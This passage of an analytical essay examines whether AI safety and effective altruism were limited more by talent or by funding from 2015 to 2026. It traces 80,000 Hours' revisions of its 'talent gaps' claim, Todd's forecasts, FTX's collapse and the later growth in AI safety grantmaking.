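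By July 2020, people had named so many constraints on the movement that Agarwalla (2020) compiled a list in *Collection of constraints in EA*, including vetting, networks and an unwillingness to take risks. Most of these diagnoses are compatible. An unknown founder is hard to vet, and a funder with too few trusted advisers avoids risks, so newcomers have fewer places to work. But the diagnoses imply different roles for the next capable person, who might become a grantmaker, a manager or a founder, and nobody had the data to say which would help most.

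### Nine misconceptions

80,000 Hours began revising its claim in November 2018, a few months before the proposals about vetting, structure and networks appeared. It wrote that readers had become increasingly confused about talent gaps since 2015 and that this was "partly our fault". It then listed nine misconceptions and corrected them, roughly as follows.

1. A field is short of particular skills, rarely of talent in general.
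2. Shortages are a matter of degree, and donations usually still help a field that mainly needs a skill.
3. An organisation can be short of both money and skills, or of neither.
4. Different problems have different shortages. Global health needs money much more than work on global catastrophes does.
5. Most of the important jobs are outside effective-altruist organisations. Universities, governments and companies could absorb far more people.
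6. An employer who highly values a recent hire may still have better things to do than hire again.
7. A shortage of a skill doesn't make it easy to get a job.
8. Higher pay doesn't always solve the problem.
9. Shortages can change quickly.

The first correction mattered most for AI safety, because 80,000 Hours specified the kinds of people it meant. It said the field needed machine learning researchers who understood the alignment problem, especially ones capable of "field-defining work", and people who understood the long-term issues and could run an academic institute or a charity of fewer than 50 staff. The field also needed researchers who could do what Flynn had called disentanglement research, and policy experts dedicated to the issue who could get influential government jobs.

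Each description combines several requirements. If one machine learning researcher in ten could do outstanding work and one in ten cared about AI safety, only one in a hundred would meet both requirements, assuming they were unrelated. 80,000 Hours reasoned that employers often have a talent gap because they need something so specific, so a gap "may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute". It also regretted that the phrase made unsuccessful applicants sound untalented, when they might be extremely talented in other ways.

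According to the seventh correction, a typical hiring process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so an organisation three times as keen to hire would accept 3 to 30% and still reject most of them. 80,000 Hours suggested that employers publish their acceptance rates, as Lewis had. A commenter doubted that these rates show how competitive a job is, since a Walmart in Washington had accepted about 2.6% of applicants.

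In its last correction, 80,000 Hours conceded part of the critics' case. It said some jobs had recently attracted so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart, though the same jobs would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier. It also warned that employers usually think about the next year or so, while a person choosing what to study needs to know what will be scarce over the next 5 to 20 years.

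The revised claim is more accurate but harder to test. People who can define a new field and already care about its problems would be scarce in any discipline, regardless of funding. To show that AI safety was unusually short of them, 80,000 Hours would still have needed to compare what one more such person would achieve with what the same money would achieve, as Todd's original definition required. The list of misconceptions doesn't include that comparison.

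### What 80,000 Hours withdrew and what it kept

In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added notices to the 2015 article and to its 2017 and 2018 surveys. It wrote that its use of "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that discussing specific skills was more useful. The older pages could mislead anyone who read them without the list of misconceptions.

80,000 Hours withdrew the general phrase and any suggestion that an able person could expect to find a job. It had also agreed that the high value employers placed on recent hires didn't mean readers should reorganise their careers around those employers. It replaced the simple choice between talent and funding with eight kinds of bottleneck, including new ideas, political influence, coordination and management.

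80,000 Hours still held that AI safety was highly constrained by particular skills. It explained that large new funders, especially Open Philanthropy, had entered the fields it cared about from 2014, and that demand for certain kinds of people had suddenly risen faster than supply. It also kept most of its advice. It said that anyone who might be a good fit for one of the scarce roles should try that first, starting with small tests and keeping a back-up plan, and should rarely put earning to give ahead of it. For people whose skills didn't match, it still recommended earning to give, or gaining skills and connections that would be useful later.

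Some readers thought very little had changed. agent18 wrote that 80,000 Hours was still making the same case in an October 2019 article summarising its key ideas. This is fair insofar as 80,000 Hours still argued that the best-suited people should work on the problems directly, but by then it had explicitly rejected the claim that talented people in general were scarce.

Todd went further in a November 2020 interview, where he still said that the movement needed specific skills but added that it also needed the capacity to absorb newcomers. Two years earlier, a commenter had asked him whether the main problem was that existing organisations couldn't absorb all the valuable people available. Todd had replied that it wasn't that simple, because sometimes the best candidate was much better than the second best.

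## How the 2015 forecasts compare with what happened

In his 2015 article, Todd expected people to become scarcer relative to money over the next two to five years, and thought the imbalance might last indefinitely. Some of his predictions came true on time, but the money he expected to keep accumulating ran short in 2023, then grew faster than ever.

### What Todd and 80,000 Hours predicted

Todd expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold in "the next couple of years", because many of them could earn a great deal but had only just started work. He expected Open Philanthropy to increase its giving from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions over the same period. 80,000 Hours explained that if $8 billion earns 5% a year, its owners have to give away $400 million a year just to stop it growing, and about $200 million more a year to use it up within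 40 years.

Todd knew of nothing that would increase the movement's capacity for direct work as quickly. He doubted that this capacity would grow tenfold in the next few years.

In the summer of 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 22 donors who were earning to give how much they expected to donate. Together they gave $5.6 million a year and expected that to rise to $16.3 million in five years. 80,000 Hours updated the figures in 2017, after Open Philanthropy had begun to pay up to half the budgets of some movement-building charities and one large donor had decided to give much more. It then projected growth from $11.1 million to $38.7 million a year.

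That is 28% a year, or three and a half times as much after five years. For Todd to be right, donations would have had to more than triple every year. The 22 donors were only some of the people he had in mind, but they included most of the larger donors to movement-building charities, so their answers were an early sign that he was too optimistic.

80,000 Hours also warned that those charities could become funding constrained unless they found new donors, especially ones who could match Open Philanthropy, which usually paid no more than half of an organisation's budget. Only about half of the $38.7 million was likely to go to them, and many had been growing by more than 50% a year. At 50% a year, a budget becomes 7.6 times as large in five years. 80,000 Hours added that there might not be much money for new projects either.

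### Money and people by 2021

Todd was right about Open Philanthropy. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), he put its grants at about $30 million a year in 2014–15 and $200–300 million by 2017. It then kept them at that level for several years while it evaluated its progress and built its staff. Its annual grants later passed $400 million. By August 2022 it had given out $500 million that year, according to a Fast Company report cited in Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022).

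He was almost certainly wrong about earning to give. Nobody seems to have tracked the donors he had in mind, but donations through the groups many of them used grew much more slowly than he expected. Todd's impression in 2021 was that donations through several of these groups had more than doubled in five years. GiveWell's donors other than Good Ventures gave about $80 million in 2019, twice as much as in 2015. Pledges from entrepreneurs in Founders Pledge did grow much faster, from $64 million in 2015 to over $3 billion, but Todd assumed that only a quarter of that would reach the movement's causes.

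Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out to earn to give, became a multibillionaire through FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that did not exist in 2015. He said he would donate most of his fortune. In July 2021 Todd estimated that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues would give $16.5 billion, more than a third of the money he counted as committed to effective altruism. At the time they were giving only millions a year, and Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value.

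He concluded that money had grown faster than people since 2015, as he had predicted. His figures support this only if they include FTX.

| | 2015 | 2021 | 2021 without FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed | $10 billion | $46.1 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Active members | 2,500 | 7,400 | 7,400 |
| Money committed per member | $4.0 million | $6.2 million | $4.0 million |

Todd called his estimates extremely rough, and he offered the figure of 2,500 members only as an illustration. But if they are about right, the money per person would have been the same in 2021 as in 2015 had it not been for one company. He also thought most of the growth in committed money had come in the previous year or two, and the number of people might have been catching up with the money between 2017 and 2019. So for most of the period of his forecast, the balance between money and people may not have moved in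 the direction he expected.

Actual donations followed a similar pattern. Todd estimated that they rose from about $160 million a year in 2015 to $420 million in early 2020, a 2.6-fold increase that he said was roughly in line with growth in the number of people. The extra money was mostly in shares and cryptocurrency that the owners had not yet sold.

Todd also calculated a "funding overhang", the annual income that the committed money could produce forever minus the cost of employing the movement's members. He assumed that donors could spend 2% of their money each year and would employ 30% of the members at $100,000 each. With the 2015 figures of $10 billion and 2,500 people, the overhang is $125 million a year. With $50 billion and 7,500 people, it is $775 million. But the overhang grows even when money and people grow at the same rate. Tripling both 2015 figures gives $375 million, although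 the amount of money per person is unchanged. A growing overhang therefore does not by itself show that people have become scarcer relative to money.

Todd's forecast about staff did hold for the movement's main organisations, which he estimated had grown by about 20% a year and roughly doubled since 2015. But there were still too few jobs. From the vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board, he estimated that the problem areas it ranked highest had about 240 supporting roles a year, including research assistants and operations staff. Perhaps 1,000 early-career members were looking for such work. The number of supporting roles depended on how many people could lead projects and manage others, so even $46 billion did not create enough of them.

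Todd expected the overhang to last at least another five years. *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022) lists a post he published the next summer, "Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'", and a reply in which Owen Cotton-Barratt explained why he didn't take the phrase to mean that money wasn't helpful.

### The shortage of 2023 and 2024

FTX collapsed in November 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, written the following year, estimates that the collapse left the movement with several hundred million dollars a year less than people had expected. Most of that money had never arrived, but people had already made plans that depended on it.

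The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them in AI safety, was affected quickly. It raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022. The fund's managers calculated in EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) that 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would have failed the new standard. The fund was spending about $1 million a month and had $992,870 left on July 3.

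In August 2023, Linch and calebp appealed for donations in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. They wanted the fund to spend $6.2 million over six months but expected only about $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had stopped promising the fund a fixed amount and instead offered $2 for every $1 from other donors. Even with this matching money, the fund would have been $4.1 million short.

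One of its managers, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects he had looked at, many more than the fund could afford. Another, Oliver Habryka, said that some of the best applications came from people who had just finished MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and wanted to continue the work they had begun there. If capable researchers like these needed only a grant the size of a modest salary to work for a year, then this part of the field was funding constrained by Todd's 2015 definition.

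The fund's worst shortage of money eased within weeks. By September 13, donors had given it about $1.1 million, which Open Philanthropy's matching increased to $3.3 million. Linch no longer thought the fund would be very funding constrained over the next six months, although it could still have used more money well.

Other grantmakers seem to have had the same experience. Wentworth (2023), in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, wrote that for years they had mostly told him they were short of people and projects to fund, but that this had reversed in the previous month or two. He was relying mainly on word of mouth, and he wasn't sure the change would last, because he thought researchers might have moved into the field a little faster than donors. A commenter attributed the change to a burst of growth brought on by FTX, followed by organisations trying to replace the money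 they had lost.

Two new grant sources received about 600 and 500 applications that year, far more than they could fund. As with the 2015 grant round, these totals don't show how many of the rejected applications were good.

Open Philanthropy, by contrast, planned to increase its giving across all causes from $650 million to $700 million in 2023, but it had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. Its staff told the same commenter that they didn't have enough qualified people to hand out the money fast enough. A researcher could therefore go unpaid because a small fund had run out of money and the much richer Open Philanthropy had nobody free to read her application.

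By the end of 2024 some organisations were short of money for another reason. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd (2025) wrote that funding had not kept up with the field's rapid growth since the release of ChatGPT. More than half of the philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can have experiences, and rationality community groups such as LessWrong and MIRI. He guessed that groups in those areas could now get only about a quarter of the available money.

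Todd had just helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He estimated that groups Good Ventures no longer supported had to be one and a half to three times as good as others to get funding. The fund had planned to give $5–15 million. It gave more than $19 million but still couldn't fill all the gaps. Todd published a list of funding gaps, nine years after urging effective altruists to think less about them. He expected other donors to fill the most urgent ones within a couple of years.

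80,000 Hours doesn't seem to have published a later count of the same donors, so it is hard to say how its 2017 projection of $38.7 million turned out. Its warning was right but early. The five years ended in the summer of 2022, when money was still plentiful. But movement-building organisations had not found enough donors to match Open Philanthropy, which provided 84% of the EA Infrastructure Fund's money that year. When Open Philanthropy changed its terms in 2023, this fund too was millions of dollars short. In 2024, movement leaders still told Rethink Priorities that their organisations could use another $86.25 million over the next year.

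### A billion dollars a year for AI safety

According to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Good Ventures had by then almost reached the rate of giving its founders needed to spend their fortune within their lifetimes. Todd's arithmetic in 2015 was about reaching this rate, although the fortune had grown a great deal since. Most of the later increase in giving went to AI.

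In May 2026 Muehlhauser, the grantmaker who had run the 2018 hiring round, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year. Later figures were in line with this. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

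Other donors were also increasing their giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, lists eleven funders that gave a total of about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other. The expected increase includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to the field in 2025.

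The number of people also grew, though less quickly. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) counted the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, for a total of about 1,100, up from 400 in 2022. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post extended this trend to May 2026 and calculated a total of about 1,400.

All these totals are probably too low. McAleese mostly counted staff at organisations known for AI safety, so he missed academics who work on it without using the label. A Coefficient Giving employee thought he had also undercounted staff at the AI companies, and that 1,400 was an underestimate. However, the list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 workers in one entry and 40 in the other, which inflates the count.

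For AI safety, Todd's doubts about tenfold growth in the workforce proved correct for only a few years. Technical staff grew from roughly 20 at the end of 2016 to 300 in 2022, mostly after 2020, and to 600 in 2025, about thirty times the 2016 number.

Funding grew even faster. AI Impacts estimated that the whole field spent $6.6 million in 2016. The eleven funders gave more than eighty times as much in 2025, not counting what AI companies spent on their own safety teams. The comparison is rough because funders often commit money to be spent over several years, but it is still the best support for Todd's long-run forecast. Recent growth also supports it. Coefficient Giving's commitments were on course to rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the number of workers would only double at the rate McAleese found.

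Some of the extra money pays for more expensive work rather than more people. Coefficient Giving was encouraging organisations to ask for more computing power and for salaries high enough to compete for the best candidates, as Naik had suggested in 2014. It still believed there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

It named its own staff's time as the main limit on what it could achieve. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated AI safety grants full time. At Coefficient Giving, he had regularly seen proposals turned down or left waiting because nobody could assess them properly, even though they were probably good enough to fund. By 2026 the largest funder in the field was making much the same complaint that Alfrink had made in 2019, based on two anecdotes, when at least one fund had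 time to spare.

Organisations could still be short of money in 2026. The writer Scott Alexander named five that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might be looking for other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving, or might be waiting for somebody to review its request. Its uses for the money might also be worthwhile but not as good as what Coefficient Giving could fund elsewhere.

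### What later events can prove about 2015–2020

A field can meet Todd's test for a talent constraint one year and fail it a few years later, as its supply of people and money changes. So neither the funding shortage of 2023 nor the billions in funding in 2026 shows whether he was right about AI safety in 2015.

A hypothetical field has $5 million a year in 2017 but only ten competent researchers, who cost $100,000 each. Another researcher would achieve a lot, but another $100,000 would achieve very little because $4 million is already unspent. Over the next six years, training programmes produce forty more researchers. Then the main donor goes bankrupt, leaving the field with $3 million a year. It can pay only thirty of its fifty researchers, so another $100,000 would immediately pay for one more. By 2023 the field has gone from being talent constrained to being funding constrained, partly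 because people heard about the shortage of researchers and trained to fill it.

A later surplus of money is no better as evidence. When the price of Facebook shares doubles, Good Ventures has far more to give, but the number of capable researchers looking for work stays the same. A funder may also leave money unspent for reasons unrelated to the supply of researchers, as Open Philanthropy did after 2017 while it built up its own staff.

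Wentworth's account is more useful here because part of it concerns the earlier period. He recalled that grantmakers could generally fund everyone whose work they found promising and still have money left. This supports Todd's diagnosis, at least for the kinds of research that grantmakers liked. But the account is second-hand, and it can't show how many of the people they turned down would have done good work.
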